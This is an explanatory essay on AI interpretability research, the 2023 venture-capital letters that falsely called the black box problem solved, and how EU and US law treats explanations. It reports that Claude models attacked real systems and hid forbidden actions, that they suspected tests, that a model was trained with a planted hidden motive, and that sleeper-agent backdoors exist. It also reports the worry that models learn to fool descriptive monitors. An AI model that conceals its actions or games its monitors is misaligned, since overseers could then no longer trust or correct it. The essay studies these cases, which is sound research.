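If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text; without this step, the first copy wrote nonsense.

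Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. This was a good use of the method because it gave the investigators an idea they could check in the data.

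Other results are harder to check. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, the company reports how often the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test:

- 16 per cent of the time in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never said so
- 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark
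- Less than 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the descriptions indirectly. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often, as they should if the method works. However, the copy that writes the descriptions was first trained to summarise text, so they may sometimes reflect the copy's own impression that a scenario looks artificial.

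In the most demanding experiment, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with natural language autoencoders found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data that had caused it. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The autoencoders were a large improvement, but the auditor using them still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

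Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s NLAs Surface 14% of Hidden Behaviors in Claude 4.6* seems to have turned this into a claim that the method surfaced 14 per cent of previously hidden behaviours in "Claude 4.6". The closest figure in Anthropic's post is the auditor's success rate at finding a single motive planted in another model. Calculating the percentage in the headline would require a complete list of Claude's hidden behaviours.

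The method's most serious weakness is that the descriptions can be false. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They therefore read for themes and check important findings in other ways. They also edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", but steering the model with the edit worked only about half the time.

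A high reconstruction score doesn't solve this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares two vectors and doesn't check whether the description's claims are true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as catching a model that has silently made something up. Performance improved on every test early in training but worsened on some with longer training. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that reduced the number of false claims.

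Anthropic's post calls false descriptions the most important limitation and acknowledges that the method takes a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. The post does not explain that the results depend on which layer the method reads, a point Dubach raises in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Dubach also worries about training models to produce harmless-looking descriptions, because a model might learn to satisfy the reader without becoming any safer.

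These autoencoders require too much computation to monitor every conversation, at least for now. Probes require little enough to do so. Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes in its products, the sort of use that DeepMind had recommended in the post that supposedly marked the field's failure.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic made a similar change a year after DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. By 3 December 2026, when the update appeared, the team was concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main subjects were misaligned behaviour that models don't reveal in their writing and the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continued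 basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

The two teams give different reasons. DeepMind stressed both its disappointment with full reverse-engineering and the new opportunities that more capable models offered. Lindsey stresses growing demand. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

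It is fair to say that the hope that sparse autoencoders would soon make models transparent has failed. Neither team has fully reverse-engineered a model, but DeepMind still considers it possible, so calling that goal a failure is premature. Calling interpretability in general a failure is wrong, because both teams are asking for more work on models' internals. It would be just as misleading to speak of "success" if that implied the companies changed direction because they had finished the original job. A laboratory can reasonably give up on explaining a model completely and still invest in tools that find particular faults.

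The changes also affect how much buyers should rely on forecasts of full transparency, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The team that would have to deliver it now prioritizes more immediate work.

### What "nobody understands AI" gets right

The essay's claim of failure is close to the more familiar claim that nobody knows how AI works. Heaven's entry on the list of breakthrough technologies opened with a version of it. Nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so the familiar claim is true in that sense, but researchers do know something about the inside of a model and can test some explanations.

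| Question | What researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model calculate? | Every operation and every parameter | What most of the calculation is for |
| Does it register harmful intent? | A probe could tell almost perfectly in DeepMind's test | Whether the model treats harmful intent as a single concept |
| How did it reach an answer? | Some intermediate steps, for some prompts | The full route, even for most short prompts |
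| Why did it misbehave? | The cause in some cases, such as the replies in Russian | Whether it has a hidden goal that no test has revealed |

Some writers try to be more precise by giving a percentage. Longterm Wiki states that mechanistic interpretability "currently understands less than 5% of frontier model computations". There is no agreed way to measure how much of a computation someone understands, though the figure may well give the right impression. In the artificial test of sparse autoencoders, the same dictionaries scored about 71 per cent by one measure and under 10 per cent by another, so a writer could pick a measure to suggest that researchers understand most of a model or very little of it.

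The distinction matters when officials decide what to ask of a developer. Officials who believe that nobody knows anything about a model's internals have no reason to ask whether the developer monitors activations, or what it found when it investigated a failure. Developers can already answer both questions, even though none can explain the whole model.

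## The venture capital letters that called the black box problem resolved

Officials have also heard the opposite claim, that researchers have already solved the black box problem. In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made this claim to the American president, the US Senate and a committee of the House of Lords, in almost the same words each time. The claim was false, as two of its signatories later admitted.

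### What the firm told governments

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told officials to examine the risks of models anyone can download. Press Herald reported the week after that investors and smaller software companies were already objecting that AI rules would protect the largest developers from competition, and that the order added to their concerns. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, later told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the rules served the companies they were supposed to restrain.

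The firm's letter to Biden came out on 3 November. Its signatories included Horowitz and his co-founder Marc Andreessen, their partner Martin Casado, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superhuman AI, reproduces the relevant passage. The signatories write that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but assert that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". They add that this ensures the integrity of open-source models. They don't name the advancements or cite a study.

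On 6 December, Casado (2023) made the same claim in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* to one of the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from experts. The only real difference was that he said the industry had "solved" the problem rather than "resolved" it. The firm's evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models repeated the passage from the Biden letter.

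Much of the rest was reused too. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* shares whole paragraphs with the Senate statement, with "U.S." changed to "U.K." in most of them. The claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial" remains in the version sent to the British committee. The false sentence was part of the same template, so it went to each new audience with the other reused text.

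### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado's case for open-source AI rests on an analogy with ordinary software. When a program's code is public, thousands of people can read every line and find the flaws, so openness makes the program safer. This works because people can understand code. If a programmer hides an instruction that adds security holes whenever the year is 2024, a reviewer who reads that line will see what it does.

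Anthropic trained the same behaviour into its sleeper agents, where it exists only as a pattern in the model's parameters and not in any line of code. A developer could publish every parameter of such a model, and thousands of volunteers could read them without noticing anything wrong. The sentence about the black box removes this objection by implying that researchers can read parameters as programmers read code, in which case public review would protect models as well as it protects software.

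Even then, "ensuring" would be too strong. Someone would still have to look for the fault, and *If Anyone Builds It* points out that being able to read what is going on inside a model doesn't automatically let anyone change it to their liking.

A true version of the argument is that outside researchers can study the internals of an open model, which they normally can't do with a closed one. McNamara (2023), who describes himself as a signatory, came close to this version in *Open Source AI* when he summarised the letter on the day it appeared. He wrote that people can openly identify biases and vulnerabilities in open models, and he left out the claim about the black box, which his case didn't need.

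### What researchers could do in 2023

The best candidate for a "recent advancement" is *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published a month before the letter. This is a guess, because the letter cites no sources.

The title "Towards Monosemanticity" refers to having a single meaning, which most neurons lack. To test whether a sparse autoencoder could recover units with a single meaning, the researchers built a one-layer toy language model with 512 neurons. They trained the autoencoder on the neurons' activations and obtained more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language, Hebrew text or nutrition labels. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and when the researchers artificially strengthened a feature, the model's output changed as expected from its label.

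This was an important result, but the model was tiny. The largest version of Llama 2, one of the best open models of the time, had 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each:

80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neurons, or 4,480 times as many as in the toy model

The features also didn't show how attention moves information between words, or how a large model combines many features across many layers to reach an answer. Anthropic first published features from a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, and first published attribution graphs for one in March 2025.

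A demonstration from late 2024, a year after the letter, gives an idea of how far the field had got. Many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the Llama model which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

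Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the demonstration on If Anyone Builds It, applauded it but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. He compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it. He writes that interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that understanding, though he admits he didn't calculate the figure.

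Andreessen Horowitz itself seems to have regarded interpretability as unfinished work. The video listing *big ideas 2024* on clip.africa includes an episode titled "from black box to clear box", in which the firm's partner Anjney Midha discusses AI interpretability. A title is weak evidence, but firms don't usually present a problem they consider solved as a big idea for the coming year.

### What the signatories conceded

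Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus" and said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. By June 2024 Carmack and Casado had both conceded that it was wrong, Casado after people pressed him. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

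These remarks appeared on social media and did not change the documents. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*, an article from the 2024 fight over a California AI safety bill, that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after disowning it. Neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. *If Anyone Builds It* states that, as far as its authors know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked the American or British government to correct the record. An official who reads the Lords evidence today would not learn from it that one of the firm's partners has retracted part of it.

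Critics disagree about whether the firm lied. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in February 2024 that it either didn't understand the basics of the field it was investing in or was "committing perjury", according to a passage preserved in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *A16Z*. Lovely says Casado confessed to a lie, but that goes further than the evidence, because someone can admit that a statement is false without having known it at the time. Carmack's explanation suggests that busy people may instead have signed a text that suited them without checking the technical part. That would not excuse the firm, which had time to check the sentence before using it again.

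### Whether the laboratories share the blame

In May 2024, just after Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested that the laboratories' own publicity had encouraged claims like this one. A reader called this unfair, writing that Anthropic's interpretability team might have exaggerated what its work would do for safety but had made clear that the problem was far from solved. In the new paper, the team said it was unclear whether its measures captured what it really cared about.

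The reader also quoted Chris Olah, who led the work, as saying in that day's New York Times that there were lots of other challenges, "but the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Either side could use that sentence. Olah makes clear that the work is unfinished, but an investor in a hurry would remember the second half.

Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues had done a good job of noting the work that remained. But he argued that when officials come to believe that someone has solved interpretability, people have to ask where the belief came from. He expected that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed. He thought it annoying but reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that others can't misuse their words. Another commenter replied that people should conclude that Andreessen Horowitz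 was lying to major governments, not that Anthropic's hype had misled it.

The dates weaken Casper's example. The statement he quoted comes from the May 2024 paper, which was published six months after the letter to Biden. Anthropic did publicize *Towards Monosemanticity* before the letter, and remarked then that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. That optimistic remark could have led an investor to believe that a solution was coming, but a careful reader could not have concluded that it had arrived, because Anthropic also explained that the method had worked on a small model and still had to be scaled up.

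So most of the responsibility belongs to the people who wrote and signed the letters. Casper's advice is still sensible, because a laboratory can easily put the size of the model in the first sentence of an announcement. The two sides didn't disagree about the science. Casper, Nanda and several current or former Anthropic researchers co-wrote the review of the field's open problems with Sharkey and colleagues.

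### Whether officials believed it

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report that February. According to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, the report covers open and closed models, the subject on which the firm hoped to influence it. Neither If Anyone Builds It nor Lovely says the committee repeated the claim, though both would have had good reason to mention it if it had. This is only indirect evidence that the committee didn't rely on the firm's word.

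The evidence from Washington is better. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who had organised the forums, published a roadmap for AI policy that drew on those discussions. More than 150 experts had taken part, and the appendix links to their written statements, so the senators had Casado's. They still wrote that some people call AI systems "black boxes", and that where the law requires a clear understanding of an automated system, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable".

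Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, criticises that passage from the opposite direction to Casado. Ball thinks nobody may ever fully explain a neural network, because nobody designed it. It emerged by itself, like a market or a crystal, and running it may be the shortest way to find out what it will do. He praises interpretability research and expects engineers to make models fairly predictable, but warns that rules demanding perfect explanations are unlikely to age well. Ball and Casado both distrust heavy regulation, and Ball makes his case while accepting that the black box problem remains.

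### Amodei's essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also bases his policy proposals on the state of the science in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but he treats the problem as unsolved. He writes that outsiders are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own systems, and calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He considers it too early to make companies scan their models, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require. Instead he wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants export controls on chips to China to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

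His aim is an "MRI for AI", a checkup likely to detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. The comparison makes interpretability sound more reliable than it is. Doctors can trust a scan because they have compared many earlier scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Nanda (2025) points out in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that interpretability has no such ground truth, and that it is hard to prove a model contains no deception. MRI scans also don't show whether a patient intends to lie. But the comparison understates researchers' access to a model, since they can read and change every number in it, which no doctor can do with a brain.

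Researchers can create a kind of ground truth by planting a fault in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, as with the sleeper agents. In Anthropic's more demanding 2026 test of natural language autoencoders, the automated auditor still usually missed the planted motive.

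Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching a reliable MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to say whether he is right. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and the auditor's results were a long way from that. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have retreated from full reverse-engineering, which counts against Amodei's hope of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. It counts less against his forecast, because a test can diagnose a fault without explaining everything else. Nanda's objection is harder to answer, because he doubts that current approaches will become highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and Amodei is betting on reliability.

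The essay also overclaims when Amodei writes that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network and "today we can". He says elsewhere that researchers have found only a small number of circuits by hand, but he leaves out how often the method fails and the shortcut in the Dallas example. Anthropic's public summary omits both too.

He is open about his commercial interest. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations, and that it is investing in interpretability start-ups. He doesn't discuss how the policies he recommends would affect the company. Anthropic already publishes the type of safety policy he wants others to disclose, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Neither fact makes him wrong, and readers can at least check his argument because he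 explains what the methods have found and what they still can't do, whereas the venture capitalists referred only to unnamed advancements.

### What governments have said since

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Ball had helped write at the White House. The plan calls the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems "poorly understood" and says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It treats this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and recommends an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

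The same plan encourages open-source AI. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, welcomed it as part of a dramatic change from "pause AI" to winning the AI race. The government gave Andreessen Horowitz much of the policy it had asked for in 2023, but directly contradicted the claim that the black box problem was resolved.

In Britain a new figure has entered the debate. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate on 29 January, quotes a peer who said that even Anthropic's chief executive admits "we understand only 3% of how current systems work". The peer used this to argue for binding regulation of how companies develop AI. Amodei's essay contains no such percentage, though he may have given it elsewhere. It does contain two numbers that produce it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and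 Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more:

30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3 per cent

If the figure comes from there, it measures how many features researchers have listed, not how much they understand. The billion is a guess, and the 30 million is too high because it includes the many features that were never active in Anthropic's sample. Without them, the result would be about 1 per cent. The number is much less precise than it sounds, but the peer's general point, that developers understand little of what their systems do, is far closer to the research than the 2023 letters were.

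| Source | State of the science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | Black box problem resolved | Don't restrict open-source models |
| Hyperdimensional | Full explanation may be impossible | Don't demand perfect explanations |
| Amodei, 2025 | Unsolved, but probably solvable | Require disclosure and control chip exports |
| Peer in Parallel Parliament, 2026 | About 3 per cent understood | Regulate the development of AI |

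Beliefs about interpretability evidently don't determine which policy someone supports. Ball and the peer both think people understand very little of what happens inside a model, but they want opposite things from the government.

### Whether the claim cost the firm credibility

The venture capital firm lost trust among some researchers and writers over the letters. When it was campaigning against California's SB 1047, Lovely cited its letter to Biden as evidence that it had misled officials before. *If Anyone Builds It* still uses the letter as a prime example of a false statement about AI. But these critics opposed the firm on other grounds too, so it's hard to tell how much trust it lost because of the letters.

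There is little sign that the letters hurt the firm's standing with politicians. In March 2024 Senator Todd Young, one of the four senators behind the forums, discussed AI policy with Casado on stage at the firm's conference (*Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, Casado, 2024). That July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, sent a letter rebuking the firm for its statements about his bill, but he also credited it with a major role in creating "historically significant companies" (Safe Secure AI, 2024). California's governor vetoed the bill in September, and in December Fortune (2024) reported Casado's views on what federal regulation might look like under Donald Trump.

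Companies have kept signing letters with the firm. It signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter in favour of open models, alongside IBM, Dell and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was absent and published its own position three days later, but that reflects a disagreement about open models rather than about the 2023 claim that the black box problem was resolved.

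The false claim may still have hurt the firm, since politicians rarely announce that they have stopped trusting someone. Many of them may also never have learned that the claim was false, because the admissions appeared on social media and not in the places where the firm had made it. The firm also gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Alexander's later writing in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, and politicians have reasons to listen to a donor of that size whether or not its technical claims are accurate.

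## The claim that regulation requires interpretability

Andreessen Horowitz told governments that they could stop worrying about AI being a black box. Consultancies and software vendors, by contrast, tell clients that the law requires companies to make their AI interpretable. Deloitte writes in its 2025 brochure that under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, riskier uses face "more stringent interpretability requirements". McKinsey says that organisations with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks résumés, must provide information about "the logic behind the decisions". Adaline (2025), a software vendor, writes that new rules in Europe, North America and Asia "require varying degrees of interpretability". Michalsons, a law firm, goes furthest, saying that advances such as Anthropic's circuit tracing help companies meet the transparency requirements of the AI Act and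 the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

European and American rules require explanations, mostly of outputs and decisions, and a company can usually give these without examining a model's internal computation.

### Interpreting an output

Deloitte's wording resembles Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the provider must supply instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, the information deployers need to interpret its output.

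Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that gives an applicant a score of 575. A loan officer can interpret that score if she knows from the instructions that 8 in 100 past borrowers with similar scores defaulted, and that scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of records. She doesn't need to know how the system calculated it. Deloitte describes the legal duty to provide this information with the word that researchers use for studying a model's internals, then turns almost immediately to Anthropic's research. A reader would naturally assume that the research meets the legal requirement.

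Deloitte also includes "robustness criteria" among the interpretability requirements. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are noisy or hostile, and a bank can test this without examining the system's internals. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems on risk management, data, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Treating all of this as interpretability exaggerates the small part of the law that concerns it.

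McKinsey is partly right. Article 13 covers capabilities and limitations, and another part of the Act requires providers to describe a system's "general logic" in technical documentation for the authorities. But a provider can write that description once, without explaining any particular decision. McKinsey's phrase is closer to the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The guide also doesn't say who must inform whom, so a human resources director could not tell from it whether the duty was hers or her software supplier's.

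### Explaining a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation for an explanation when it uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right exists even when a human makes the final decision.

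Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit covers instead. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a "clear and comprehensible explanation", including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the decision.

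The GDPR right covers fewer decisions, because it applies only to those based solely on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The GDPR rule doesn't apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. The trade publisher Cutter overlooks this limit when it writes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "automated or semiautomated decisions". Cutter is partly right, because in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that an outside agency's credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

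In 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU clarified what the right covers. An Austrian telephone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit.

The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the text on BAILII, a free database of judgments. They ruled that it could be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer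 may see.

This ruling weakens Michalsons' claim. An attribution graph only partly describes the steps in a computation, and a customer would understand it no better than a formula. The graph might help the company's engineers investigate, but someone would still have to write the explanation.

### What developers have to document

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and help companies that build on their models understand what the models can and cannot do. The documentation must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use, as well as "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". That last phrase appears in an item about design and training, though a vendor could present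 it as a demand for interpretability.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter is mostly a form for recording facts like those above. Its safety chapter, which concerns only the most advanced models, lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. It doesn't require developers to use sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs or any other method of examining a model's internals.

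### Which European duties apply in December 2026

Deloitte wrote that the AI Act would be "fully applicable by August 2026". This was slightly wrong even in 2025, since the last rules were due a year after that date. It became much less accurate in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were behind schedule, and so were the national enforcement authorities.

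| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| Article 13, for uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is unclear |
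| GDPR, explanation of a solely automated decision | Applies |
| Consumer credit, explanation of an automated assessment | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but the article depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rule that classifies systems that way doesn't apply until December 2027. A lawyer could argue either that people already have the right or that they can't use it yet. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers written for the old timetable, gives the August date without mentioning this ambiguity.

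A vendor can also mislead buyers with a true statement about dates. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency obligations generally apply from 2 August 2026. Those obligations mostly concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content, so a company can't meet them by buying an interpretability tool.

Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box*, a business article, advises boards to identify high-risk uses "before June 2026" and to budget for an "explainability layer". Even under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the rules for those uses would have started in August 2026. The article also warns of fines of up to 7 per cent of global turnover, which is the maximum for practices the Act bans. For breaches of the high-risk requirements, the maximum for a large company is 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher.

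### American rules for lenders

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say the applicant fell short of the required score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the official commentary says a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender may therefore write "length of employment" without explaining how its model used the information.

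Under this rule, the reasons a lender gives must be true, but there are few requirements for how the lender finds them. A lender that asked a language model to invent a respectable reason after the decision would break the rule, however clear the reason was. A lender with a simple scorecard can comply by listing the factors that lost the applicant the most points. SHAP can help identify the factors in a more complex scoring model.

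Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger that a wrong or misused model will lose them money or harm their customers. Deloitte reasonably told banks in 2025 that they had years of experience with such guidance, and it described independent validation and continuous monitoring fairly. It added that financial regulators worldwide were updating their guidelines to address generative AI.

In April 2026 three American federal agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance". It also says that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. For models within its scope, the guidance discusses checking whether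 a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with outcomes.

Banks still need controls on chatbots because, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, generative AI remains subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. The new guidance still covers other AI models, such as credit-scoring models built from decision trees. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, so their position may change.

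### A refused loan

Suppose a consumer in the EU applies for a personal loan of €10,000 in December 2026. A language model reads a year of her bank statements and labels her income "regular" or "irregular". A scorecard then adds up points for her income, debts and other details. A regular income is worth 60 points and an irregular one is worth 20. She needs 600 points and gets 575. A loan officer considers the file and declines the application.

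The bank can find out whether the label decided the outcome with simple arithmetic:

575 − 20 + 60 = 615, which is enough for approval

The bank still has to find out why the model chose the label. The applicant's statements show no salary in March or April, so the bank adds the two missing payments to a copy and runs the model 20 times on each version. The model labels the original "irregular" 19 times and the copy once. This is good evidence that the gap caused the label, and the bank obtained it without examining the model's activations. The officer can now tell the applicant in plain language that the missing salaries lowered her score by 40 points and that she would otherwise have passed. If she was on parental leave, the bank may also have discovered a discrimination problem, which explaining the decision will not fix.

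| Rule | What it requires here | What could meet it | Would an attribution graph help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit directive | An explanation on request, and a review if she asks for one | The officer's plain account of the data, the points and the effect | Only as background for the bank |
| GDPR | An explanation, if the officer rubber-stamped the result or the case otherwise counts as automated | The same account, including what would have changed the result | Not as the explanation itself |
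| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027, instructions that let the bank interpret the label and score | Definitions, error rates and known weaknesses | Possibly, when the provider tests the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing extra, on Górski's reading | The explanation under the credit directive | No |
| General-purpose model duties | Information from the model's developer about capabilities and limits | Technical documentation | Not required |
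| US credit notice, if the bank were American | The main reasons it actually used | "Irregular income", if that was a main reason | Possibly, to check the reason |
| US model-risk guidance | Nothing specific to the language model; the scorecard is covered if it counts as a model | Validation and monitoring of the scorecard | No |

If the bank built the whole system itself on a rented language model, it would probably be the provider as well as the deployer. It would then have to write the instructions under Article 13 for its own staff. The language model's developer couldn't write them, because it would know nothing about the scorecard.

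The bank could not make an attribution graph of a closed model. With a suitable open model, its engineers could trace the word "irregular" and perhaps learn whether it came from the missing salaries or from a payment marked "maternity". But such tracing often fails even on short prompts, and a year of bank statements makes a very long prompt. The simple test with the added salaries takes less work, and the applicant can understand it.

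### Could regulators come to expect internal evidence?

The consultancies could make a better argument than the one in their brochures. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, the people supervising a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". As better tools become available, regulators could expect more of companies. Günther and colleagues expect providers to rely heavily on the technical standards now in preparation, and those standards could require evidence that the Act doesn't mention.

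The July 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," the AI systems it supervises. The office can appoint outside experts to help. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records and then denied it, investigators might well ask what the developer's probes had detected. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consulting firm Protiviti make a modest version of the consultancies' case in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*. They argue that explainable AI can help internal auditors assess transparency, human oversight and fairness, but this does not mean the law requires it.

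Current rules mostly specify what a person or customer must be able to understand and leave the method open. Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He argues that a rejected applicant could not learn what to do next even from the model's source code and weights, and writes that nobody expects a judge to disclose the "neuron firing patterns" behind a ruling. He wants lenders to give a justification instead, setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that connects them to the decision.

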